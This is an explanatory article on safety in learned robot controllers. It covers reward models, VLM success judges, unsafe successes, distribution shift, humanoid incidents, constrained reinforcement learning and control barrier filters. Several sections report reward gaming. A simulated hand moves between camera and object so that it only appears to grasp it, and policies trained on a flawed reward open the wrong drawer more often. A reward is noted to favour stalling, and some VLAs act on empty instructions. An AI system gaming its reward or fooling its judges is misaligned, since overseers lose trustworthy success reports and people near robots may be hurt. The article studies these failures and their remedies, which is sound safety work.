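One well-known reward that robots can game was learned from human judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method, which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers tested in 2017. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A network learns a reward that fits these choices, and the robot practises to increase it.

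The method taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. But according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters couldn't judge depth from a flat image. The researchers fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

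Robots now often train on rewards from vision-language models, which can make similar mistakes. *Robometer* (2026) presents a general reward model that scores a robot's attempt from images and an instruction. When its developers tested it on robot practice, Robometer correctly identified 18 successes and labelled no failed attempts as successful, whereas an earlier model, RoboReward, did so for many.

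Robometer did much worse on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues used its scores as the reward and counted how often the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed to open the right one. They also ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
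|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Exact task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other drawers put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A team watching only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer worked. Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure was still high because in most other failures the robot made hardly any progress, and these were easy to recognise.

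Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a standard result. If training maximises the reward $r$ but pays a price $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy produces each trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Under mild optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace, even if successes score higher. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and $\beta$ were 0.5, the formula predicts that successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates were 27% and 25%.

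To repair the reward, the team copied the simulator's final state, moved every drawer except the requested one back to its starting position, and had Robometer score new images of the result. The robot could then earn no reward by opening the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer failures stayed near their starting level, but the share of attempts in which the robot pulled the upper drawer further out still rose by 4.7 percentage points. The repaired reward was harder to exploit but still incomplete, because it did not penalize disturbing the other drawer.

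### Correcting repeated high-scoring failures

To put an object in a drawer, a robot must open the drawer, place the object inside and then close the drawer. A robot that only closes an empty drawer produces almost the same final image as one that completes the whole task. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed a reward for tasks like this, in which later stages depend on earlier ones.

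Their reward model has a memory, so its score depends on the whole attempt so far. The team trained it partly on demonstrations with the stages in the wrong order, such as opening, closing and then placing, and set the target score to zero from the first misplaced stage onwards. It scored a correct demonstration above a reordered copy 90% of the time, compared with 55% for an earlier model, ReWiND.

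The policy first imitates 20 demonstrations of the task and then practises with this score as its reward at every step. The system also receives a true label of success or failure at the end of each attempt, and uses it to correct the reward model as follows:

1. It flags an attempt that failed even though its score rose above 0.65 at some point.
2. If three attempts in a row at the same task are flagged, it adjusts the reward model to lower the scores throughout all three.
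3. If an attempt is not flagged, the count goes back to zero.

On 18 simulated tasks that were new to the reward model, RoboLongR had an average success rate of 31.8%, compared with 22.6% for practice with ReWiND's reward and 7.8% for imitation alone. Without the correction step, RoboLongR's average was 28.4%, so most of its advantage came from other parts of the design. On four real tasks, the robot succeeded in 23 of 40 trials with RoboLongR and 10 of 40 with ReWiND.

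The rule of three works best for frequent errors. If one attempt in ten were a high-scoring failure, it would take about 1,100 attempts on average to get three in a row, but the real robots had only 120 practice attempts per task. Chen and colleagues also warn that lowering the scores of a whole attempt can penalise useful early steps. For instance, if a robot opens the drawer properly and then forgets the object, the correction also makes opening the drawer less rewarding.

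The reward can also favour an attempt that never finishes. Success ends the episode without a bonus, while an unfinished attempt keeps earning its score at every step. With the team's discount factor of 0.99, a robot that waited for 300 steps at a score of 0.9 per step would collect about 86 more points, whereas finishing immediately would earn it at most 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their correction doesn't remove this incentive.

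### Why long tasks and cameras hide both faults

Harm in the middle of a long task may not be visible at the end. If the espresso robot hits someone's hand while reaching for a cup, the final image shows only a full cup. Checking a few more images would probably miss the collision too. Luo and colleagues gave Robometer eight images per attempt. If an attempt lasts 200 seconds, eight evenly spaced images are 25 seconds apart, so a half-second collision has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of them.

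Progress scores can also go wrong over a long attempt. Mao and colleagues note that many reward models treat a robot as getting steadily closer to its goal over time. Real attempts include mistakes, retries and recoveries, so such a model may score a mistake as progress just because it came late in the attempt.

Cameras are especially poor at showing contact. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether recorded attempts had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so random guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly with tight contact. When the evidence was unclear, the model whose reasoning the team examined tended to call an attempt a success, which is the more dangerous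 error in a reward. Newer models may do better, but a camera still can't show how hard a gripper is pressing.

A judge can also become less sensitive to failures as the robot improves, even if the robot never trains on its verdicts. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to place a cube in a tray, using the simulator's exact results to select its training data. A vision-language model judged each attempt from a low camera in front of the tray. The arm often failed by holding the cube over the tray without letting go. In a separate test, the model wrongly accepted 148 of 160 such failures when the bottom of the cube was below the tray's rim, and none of 160 when it was above.

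| | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Cube still held above the tray floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of these failures that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted failures, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Training was worthwhile because the robot made far fewer undetected mistakes overall. But the judge missed half of the remaining failures of this type, because more of them were now hidden behind the rim. A team that had measured the judge's miss rate only at the start would have underestimated it later. The arm followed a simple script with a few adjustable settings, so the effect may be different for a large neural network.

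### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy for an incomplete reward is to subtract a penalty for each kind of harm. In the bystander example, the careful method scores higher only if the penalty for each collision exceeds 150,000 points. If the collision happened once in 10,000 attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 15 million points, and a robot that practised 1,920 times, as in box assembly, would have an 83% chance of never experiencing it. Penalising frequent warning signs, such as moving fast near a person or pressing hard, makes more sense, although the robot then needs sensors that can measure them. Engineers can also set a limit on the total of these penalties instead of subtracting them from the reward, which is the idea behind constrained optimisation.

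Penalties that are too broad can ruin the task. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward whenever the robot moved an object not named in the instruction. This failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers slightly.

Human raters can judge things that are hard to write as a formula, and adding a criterion can change what a robot does. For example, after practice, Amin and colleagues' robot largely stopped folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, even though each attempt started with the shirt in a position that had often led to this mistake. The same approach might also reduce rough handling, if raters can see it.

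The criteria would be more useful if kept separate, because a single merged label gives a spilled coffee and a late one the same penalty. Raters also need time, since watching every practice attempt at box assembly at normal speed could take up to 320 hours. They need a good view as well, since the 2017 grasping illusion fooled human raters.

Another option is to limit how far the policy may drift from demonstrated behaviour. RECAP and Mao and colleagues' weighted imitation both do this by training the policy on recorded actions. Such limits should discourage movements that nobody has recorded, but they do much less to prevent mistakes the policy already makes. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler training only slowed the problem. Policies trained with Robometer also ended up about as far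 from the start as policies trained with rewards that didn't cause these failures, so measuring distance alone would not have revealed which robots were opening the wrong drawer.

Checks from another viewpoint work better against rewards that a robot can game. When Guan and colleagues let a judge choose the training data for the tray task, the robot often left the cube on the table behind the tray, which could look like a success from the low front camera. Final success was 75.6%. Using a second camera view to check each attempt the judge had accepted raised this to 94.0%, close to the 97.0% reached with perfect labels. In the other seven settings, success was already about 85% to 96% without the second view. Adding it helped less in six of them, and success fell slightly in the seventh.

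Making the judge stricter helped less reliably. In one block-stacking setting, a very high threshold reduced the success rate from 91.4% to 72.8%, because it also rejected about two thirds of genuine successes. Navasardyan and colleagues found that cropping the images to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by only about two percentage points.

Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the robot with several judges not used in its training. If its score rises by 20 points with the training judge but by 5 with the others, only a quarter of the improvement is confirmed. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Several models using the same camera may all miss a cube hidden behind the rim, and their output won't mention a collision unless someone asks about it.

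### Does imitation keep strange strategies rare?

Developers can reasonably reply that much of this is less likely with modern robots. The robot in the 2017 experiment began with random actions, so it could stumble on almost any trick. A modern robot usually starts by copying people, who don't hide objects from the camera to look successful. If its starting policy almost never does something, the robot has little chance of being rewarded for it during practice.

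The theory supports this reply. In the formula above, a trajectory with zero probability under the starting policy keeps zero probability, however high its reward. The practice methods also explore cautiously. Amin and colleagues write that their robot finds new solutions mainly through the policy's randomness and human corrections, and they consider this approach reasonable when the policy already acts sensibly. The drawer experiments are consistent with the reply, since the failure that increased was one the starting policy already made 14% of the time.

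That last result also shows that the reply leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as opening the wrong drawer. Training against a flawed reward made that mistake nearly twice as common in simulation and almost three times as common on the real arm. If people sometimes bump the grinder while demonstrating, a policy that copies them will too, and practice may make the bumps more frequent if they save time. Practice can also produce new movements, like the wiggling that Physical Intelligence's cable-plugging robot learned, even though its training penalised large departures from the original policy. A better test of the reply would be to train the same robot on the same flawed reward twice, starting once from random actions and once from imitation, and count the harmful strategies that appear each time.

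If the main danger is that training makes existing mistakes more common, a team can look for those mistakes beforehand. Luo and colleagues recommend running the starting policy, having a person or simulator label each kind of failure, and checking whether any kind scores higher than the attempts it could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. But it only works for failures that someone thought to label and that the starting policy produces often enough to appear in a few hundred attempts.

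## How can a trained controller hurt people or damage things?

A robot can cause harm even if its reward covers every hazard, because the policy can get an object's position wrong, press too hard or react too late. The amount of harm depends on the robot's weight and speed, what it is holding and who is nearby.

### From a wrong movement to an injury

When an arm hits someone, the harm depends largely on the arm's kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. If the moving part weighs 10 kg, it has 5 joules of energy at one metre per second and 20 joules at two.

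A robot arm can crush someone at any speed. Suppose the arm traps a hand against a countertop while the policy's target position is 3 cm beyond the hand. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 300 newtons, about the weight of 30 kg, until the target changes or something stops the arm.

A robot can also drop or spill what it is carrying, or touch something hot. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 66 simulated tasks with hazards such as heated cookware and fragile objects. Heat was the hardest to avoid of the five kinds of hazard tested. The best of four policies, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 35% of attempts safely when the hazard was heat, compared with 47% when the danger came from doing steps in the wrong order. In one attempt that counted as a success, the robot lifted a pot but spent about 40% of the time too close to the heat. An ordinary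 camera doesn't measure temperature, so a policy has to infer it from clues such as a glowing stove ring.

Robots can operate appliances without being asked. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, as might happen if speech recognition failed. All six moved the arm in every one of 200 attempts. Five completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of attempts, and one of these five most often put a wine bottle on a rack or turned on the stove. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" didn't keep any model still.

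Humanoid robots can hurt people by falling. If a 60 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 470 joules, more than 90 times the energy of the arm moving at one metre a second. Cutting the power, which stops many arms, can make a balancing robot fall.

Some harm comes after the robot has finished. A stove left on can start a fire an hour later, and a chair with a loose leg may hold until someone heavy sits on it. Short tests miss this kind of harm. In Jang and colleagues' tests, for example, each attempt ended after at most 300 steps.

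### Unsafe successes

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots do something risky while completing a task. It added eight checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks. An attempt counted as unsafe if, for instance, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, or the robot moved a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm or tilted an object it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. The checks applied only where they made sense, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

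Fifteen of the 18 policies tested on tabletop tasks succeeded more than 90% of the time, but 18% to 28% of their attempts were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successes were unsafe, depending on the policy. The training method made no obvious difference to safety in the tabletop tasks. The two policies whose training included reinforcement learning were unsafe in 23.6% and 21.8% of attempts, compared with 18.0% to 28.2% for the 16 trained by imitation.

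These figures aren't injury rates, because the simulated scenes contained no people and a nudge of 6 mm rarely hurts anyone. Simulators also calculate brief contact forces imprecisely. In a small trial with a real arm, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe, but the trial used only two of the eight kinds of check.

The two studies differ on whether more capable policies are safer. Lyu and colleagues found that they were, with 12.5% of OpenVLA-OFT's successes unsafe, compared with 37.5% of the weakest policy's. In Fan and colleagues' kitchen tests, about half of each policy's attempts were unsafe, even though one policy succeeded 81.9% of the time and another 43.1%. Better control probably prevents some accidents, but it can't make up for leaving hazards out of the training and the success check.

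### Unfamiliar surroundings

Distribution shift is the best-measured cause of mistakes. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs on 40 simulated tasks, first under normal conditions and then with 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images, reworded instructions and faulty joint readings. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%.

Blocking part of the camera's view reduced the models' success the most, to a third of its usual level on average. This is worrying because a person who leans in front of a robot can block its camera just when it most needs to react to them.

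The models also had different weaknesses. π0.5 kept 67% of its usual success rate under mild motion blur but only 0.5% under strong blur, while another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at every blur level. Testing one model therefore reveals little about how another will perform under the same disturbance.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared released models on standard tasks and on altered versions of them. The three models below are the ones for which the researchers could closely follow the official test procedure.

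| Model | Standard tasks | Camera changed | Robot changed | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 96.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 94.9% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 94.2% |

The models score almost the same on the standard tasks but differ by up to 26 points when the camera changes. The altered tasks come from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which had found that models were most vulnerable to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) reports that camera changes in those earlier tests cut success from over 90% to below 30%. Newer models seem to perform better when the camera changes, but a bumped camera can still cause many failures.

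Real robots have the same problem. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot trained with several camera positions succeeded in only 5 of 30 trials of a task with a headphone stand when the camera was in a new position. Training the policy to act consistently across views raised this to 14. With this training, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials of a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less precise alignment.

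A failed attempt is harmless if the robot simply misses, but Lyu and colleagues found that risk can rise before the success rate falls. As they degraded the images, policies came closer to hazards while still finishing many of their tasks. A company that tracked only completed tasks could miss this increase in risk. In tests, outsiders have also deliberately made robots act harmfully.

### Acting confidently on a misread image

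A robot may reach for the wrong place even when its cameras show the right one. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took simulated tasks that six VLAs had learned and swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five VLAs almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same and reached the requested object in only 42 of 200 attempts.

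π0.5 hadn't lost track of the object. When the team moved a wine bottle, the part of the network that processes the bottle's name focused on its new position. But the instruction also influenced the arm through a more direct route, which pulled it towards the old position. Blocking this route raised the number of correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200, using a stricter count. With the objects in their usual places, blocking it made almost no difference, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the fault.

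A home robot told to pick up a sponge could grab a knife that someone left in the sponge's usual place.

A policy's confidence is an unreliable warning of failure. A well-calibrated robot succeeds in about 90% of the attempts in which it is 90% confident. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that VLAs often aren't well calibrated. Imitation contributes to this because it teaches a policy which action a person took, not whether its own attempt is likely to succeed.

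General vision-language models also struggle to recognise danger. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang and Huang (2026) asked three of them to judge whether a simulated robot was touching something or about to. The best score on either question was 56 out of 100, with each type of situation weighted equally.

### Reacting too late

A policy can interpret an image correctly but act on it too late. If someone reaches into the robot's path just after the cameras take an image, π0.7 may take 0.54 seconds to respond, which includes 0.3 seconds until the next action chunk and a delay of up to 0.24 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 27 cm in that time, unless the low-level controller stops it sooner.

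When Chen and colleagues delayed the commands to the simulated robot, the models kept an average of 48% of their usual success. When the researchers dropped some commands instead, the models kept 70%, and every model did better with dropped commands than with late ones. One likely reason is that a late command was chosen for a situation that no longer exists. The experiment measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show how often a delay would cause a collision with a person.

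### Early mistakes with late effects

A robot's mistake can become dangerous well after the robot makes it. If a coffee robot doesn't lock the portafilter fully into the machine, nothing looks wrong while it fetches a cup, but hot water can spray out under pressure when the robot starts the pump. By then, it may be holding the cup under the leak.

*CalVLA* (2026) points out that a robot can keep acting confidently after a missed grasp or a failed placement. A policy without memory is especially likely to do this if the next image looks normal.

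In the attempts that broke a force limit in Fan and colleagues' tests, the force typically stayed too high for only one control step in the tabletop tasks and four in the kitchen tasks, or at most a fifth of a second. When a robot pushed a neighbouring object out of place, however, the object typically stayed out of place for more than 40 steps. If the object ends up near the edge of the table, a later movement may knock it off.

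Those steps still add up to only seconds, and Chen and colleagues' attempts lasted at most 220 steps. The evidence on mistakes that cause harm minutes later is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from how small errors spoil the later stages of long tasks.

### Changes after retraining

Companies retrain their controllers on recordings from working robots, which can help, as it did at Weave's laundromat. But retraining changes the whole network, so it can also alter behaviour nobody meant to change.

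The closest experiments used data chosen by researchers instead of recordings from customers. Jang and colleagues tried to teach a model to stay still when it had no task. They trained it three times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices during training. They then gave each version an empty instruction, meaningless text and vague requests such as "do something".

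| Random seed | Success on normal tasks | Attempts in which the arm stayed still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 87.5% to 100% |
| 1 | 91.5% | 1% to 57% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 25% to 81% |

The ranges cover the different kinds of instruction. All three versions nearly always avoided touching anything when they had no task, so the training did part of what the team wanted. But one version usually stayed still while another often drifted, a difference that success on normal tasks wouldn't have revealed. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three versions moved every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of attempts.

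Retraining can also make a robot safer. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of its own successful attempts, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe one. Across three seeds, the share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. The best version reached 94.5%, and the other two averaged about 89%. A company that retrains a robot after testing it can't assume that the old safety results still apply.

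### Accidents so far

Robots killed people long before any robots learned from camera images. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes three early accidents with programmed machines. In 1979, the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed Robert Williams in a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan, where he was fetching parts by hand because the inventory system was faulty. In 1981, a robot arm in Japan killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had climbed over its safety fence and accidentally switched it on. In 1984, the back end of a robot crushed an American die-casting operator who had crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal.

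These machines hurt people by carrying out their movements with a person in the way, which they could do without misreading an image. Factories adopted better fences, sensors and rules in response, but fences are of little use around a robot that folds laundry in a living room.

Something similar seems to have happened at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, in 2026. A humanoid robot was performing martial arts when a kindergarten boy leaned in, and its spinning kick hit him in the stomach. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, says that the robot was a Unitree G1 performing programmed moves and that the boy reportedly had no serious injury. His parents said that staff were operating the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español.

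*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, the main failure was letting a child come within reach of a kicking robot.

Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons and cites experts who say a kick that strong can cause young children severe pain and sometimes internal injuries. The limit in Fan and colleagues' tests is 200 newtons, so a robot could pass their force check and still be dangerous to a child. Lim also reports that a G1 injured a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi in March.

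In August 2026 a humanoid crashed in Beijing while practising for the World Humanoid Robot Games. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which the robot sprints past the finish line, hits a padded wall without slowing down, stumbles backwards and falls in a shower of sparks. Several camera angles suggest the crash was real, although Landymore's outlet couldn't confirm it independently. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree H1 and says it veered off course. The competition required robots to run autonomously, but that doesn't establish who or what was controlling this one when it crashed.

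Two later incidents also involved humanoids. In one, a robot that was supposed to mimic human movements kicked a remote from an engineer's hand during a test in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). In the other, in October, Unitree's new H2-X failed a side flip on stage and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

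| Incident | Learned controller? | Who was operating the robot? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1979 | No | It was running automatically | Why it was active while Williams was in the rack |
| Japan, 1981 | No | Urada switched it on by accident | Why he climbed the fence |
| United States, 1984 | No | It was part of an automated system | Whether he thought the back of the robot was safe |
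| Shanxi, March 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | How badly the child was hurt |
| Xinjiang, reported June 2026 | Not reported; moves described as programmed | Staff, according to the parents | Whether the robot could detect people |
| Beijing, August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Why it didn't stop, and whether it veered |
| Remote control, September 2026 | Not reported | An engineer was holding the remote | Whether the kick was a malfunction |
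| Hangzhou, October 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Why the flip failed |

None of these reports links an injury to a controller that learned a long task from camera images. Some of the humanoids may have used reinforcement learning for balance, as many walking robots do, but that is very different from learning a long household task from images.

This is only weak evidence that such policies are safe, because few of them have worked near the public for long. Sunday's trial in 20 homes, for instance, probably involved about 69 hours of folding. Most of the 2026 incidents became known through videos of shows, tests and sports events. A minor injury in a warehouse or home would be less likely to attract attention, and a fire from an unattended stove might never be linked to the robot that turned it on.

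## What can keep the robot within safe limits while it learns and works?

Engineers can build safety limits into a robot's training or add them around a finished policy. Every limit relies on information, such as the force on the gripper or the distance to the nearest person, and protects people only while that information is correct.

### Setting a limit during training

In the example of the espresso robot and the bystander, each collision had to cost more than 150,000 points before the careful method scored higher. Few engineers would guess that number. In constrained reinforcement learning, they don't have to. They define a cost $c_t$ that is separate from the reward, and decide how much of it they will accept on average:

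$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

If the cost is 1 for every collision, then $d = 0.001$ allows an average of one collision in 1,000 attempts. The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price, using an expression called the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; \big[\, J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d) \,\big]$$

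Here $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of it. The robot practises with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, while the algorithm keeps adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The penalty weight rises while the robot is over the limit and falls when the robot is under it. The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight changes.

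The fast method in the espresso example hits someone once in 100 attempts, and the careful one never does. The collision penalty therefore rises to about 150,000, where the two methods score the same. If these are the only methods available, the best policy within the limit of one collision in 1,000 attempts still uses the fast one in every tenth attempt, the most the limit allows.

A limit on the average also allows rare but severe accidents. Suppose the greatest force on a person during each attempt must average no more than 1 newton. A robot that touches someone with 1 newton in every attempt meets this limit, but so does one that touches nobody in 999 attempts and hits someone with 1,000 newtons in the next. The limit guarantees only that no more than one attempt in 1,000 can reach 1,000 newtons. A stricter rule would limit the average over the worst 1% of attempts, which is 1 newton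 for the first robot and 100 for the second. But measuring that average accurately takes a great many attempts.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another strict measure, the share of episodes with at least one violation. Its method, RSGF-RL, trained whole-body movements for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The policy broke its limits in far fewer episodes than one trained with ordinary PPO, and eventually earned a similar reward. On a squatting task, it was also safer than a policy trained with PPO and a Lagrangian, and performed about as well.

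Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour matched RSGF-RL on safety and performance once the researchers found a suitable penalty. This suggests that the main benefit of a constrained method is that engineers don't have to search for the right penalty.

The limit applies to the policy at the end of training, in situations like those it practised. Early in training, the robot may exceed the limit constantly, which is acceptable in a simulator but not next to a person.

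### Limiting force and letting people take over

A force limit in the low-level controller applies from the first practice attempt, whatever the policy commands. For example, the soft-spring control described earlier caps how hard the arm can push. It needs only the stiffness setting and the joint positions, so it still works when the camera is blocked. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* describes this kind of layering, in which a planning model can work with controllers specific to each robot body that avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep the robot balanced.

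The spring limit covers steady pressing, but not the blow when a moving arm first hits someone. If a part with mass $m$ moves at speed $v$ and hits something with stiffness $k$, all its energy goes into squeezing the "spring", and the peak force is

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{mk}$$

If a 10 kg part moving at one metre a second hits a hand with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 870 newtons. At a tenth of that speed, it is about 87 newtons, so the arm needs a speed limit as well.

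Whether a force is harmless also depends on what the robot is holding. Ten newtons spread over a square centimetre of rubber fingertip is gentle, but the same force on a square millimetre of knife point produces 100 times the pressure. Some jobs also require more force than others. Baristas often tamp coffee with more than 100 newtons, so a 10-newton limit suitable for plugging in a cable would prevent the robot from making espresso. Engineers have to raise the limit for tamping, and the robot then needs a reliable way to detect when that stage has begun.

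During practice, a person can also take over, as HIL-SERL's operators did. Human takeover covers hazards that nobody wrote down, but it depends on the operator's attention and reaction time. A team can count safety takeovers and use constrained training to limit them, so that the policy learns to avoid the situations that made the operator step in.

### A filter that slows the arm near people

Once the robot is at work, a safety filter can check each action before it reaches the motors. Many filters use a control barrier function, which *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) lists as one of the three main tools for certifying that a controller is safe. An arm moving straight towards a person standing still shows how such a function works.

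Let $x$ be the distance between them and $u$ the arm's approach speed, so $x$ shrinks at the rate $u$. The arm has to stay at least 0.2 m away. The barrier function is the margin it has left:

$$h(x) = x - 0.2$$

The arm is safe as long as $h$ isn't negative. Braking only when $h$ reaches zero would be too late, so the filter limits how quickly the margin can shrink, in proportion to how much of it remains:

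$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The margin shrinks at the speed of approach, so $dh/dt = -u$. Substituting this gives a speed limit:

$$u \le \gamma\,(x - 0.2)$$

With a gain $\gamma$ of 2 per second and a person 0.5 m away, the speed limit is $2 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.6$ metres per second. The filter leaves a command of 0.4 metres per second from the policy unchanged, but cuts a command of 1.0 to 0.6.

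Even an arm that always moves at the highest permitted speed never uses up its margin, which shrinks as $h(t) = 0.3\,e^{-2t}$. After one second, the arm is 24 cm from the person and can approach at only 8 cm a second. A real arm moves in several directions and must meet many limits at once, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step to find the permitted action closest to the policy's.

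The proof assumes that the measured distance is correct. If the cameras overestimate it by an error $e$, the filter calculates

$$u \le \gamma\,(x + e - 0.2)$$

and the arm can approach until the true distance is $0.2 - e$.

| Camera overestimates distance by | Speed limit at a true 0.5 m | Closest the arm can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 m/s | 20 cm |
| 10 cm | 0.8 m/s | 10 cm |
| 20 cm | 1.0 m/s | Right up to the person |
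| 30 cm | 1.2 m/s | Hits the person at up to 0.2 m/s |

Engineers can subtract the largest error they expect from the measured distance. With an allowance of 10 cm, the speed limit at a measured half metre falls to 0.4 metres per second, and the guarantee holds again as long as the error never exceeds 10 cm. No allowance helps if the cameras miss the person altogether.

The calculation is also for a person who is standing still. If they walk towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, that speed must be subtracted from the arm's speed limit. At half a metre, the limit becomes −1.0 metres per second, which means the arm would have to back away at that speed. An arm bolted to a counter soon runs out of room to back away, and no software can then keep the distance.

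### How well filters work with learned policies

*WBAG* (2026) tested a filter on VLAs in Safe-LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles. Like many such filters, it can break a limit when no action satisfies all of them, but its calculation penalizes this heavily. It protects every moving part of the arm, including the fingers, and accounts for the shape of any object the robot has grasped. If it ignored that shape, a robot could keep its gripper clear of a vase but knock the vase over with the pan it is carrying.

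The scene stayed safe in 70.9% of attempts with an earlier filter called AEGIS and in 97.4% with the full version of WBAG. With the full version, the robot completed its task safely in 59.4% of attempts, so in about 38% it stayed safe but didn't finish. A simpler version covered more of the scene but protected only the end of the arm. It raised the share of safe attempts to 82.8% but reduced safe successes from 55.6% to 46.3%, apparently because it interfered with the task.

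A filter also has to act late enough in the control process, because a robot may not follow a safe reference movement exactly. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026), learned policies moved a humanoid's joints to follow a reference movement. Engineers often penalise collisions between the robot's own limbs when training such policies, but the penalties didn't prevent these collisions. In simulation, the researchers filtered the reference movement so that the limbs never collided in it, but the robot could still break the collision limit while trying to follow it. They concluded that the robot needs an explicit filter when it runs, even for hazards that engineers could anticipate in training.

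### Predicting that an attempt will fail

A filter works only with limits that engineers have written as formulas. Failure detectors instead detect signs that an attempt is going wrong, such as a grasp that is about to slip. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a detector called SAFE that predicts failures in unfamiliar situations from a VLA's internal signals, which are the numbers the network computes as it turns images into actions. A small extra network can learn from recordings of successful and failed attempts which patterns in these numbers tend to come before a failure.

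The robot can also stop and ask for help when its policy is uncertain. A policy with some randomness can propose several action chunks for the same image, and if they differ widely, the robot can treat that as uncertainty. This check can miss mistakes that the policy makes consistently, such as reaching for an object's old position, because the chunks might all agree.

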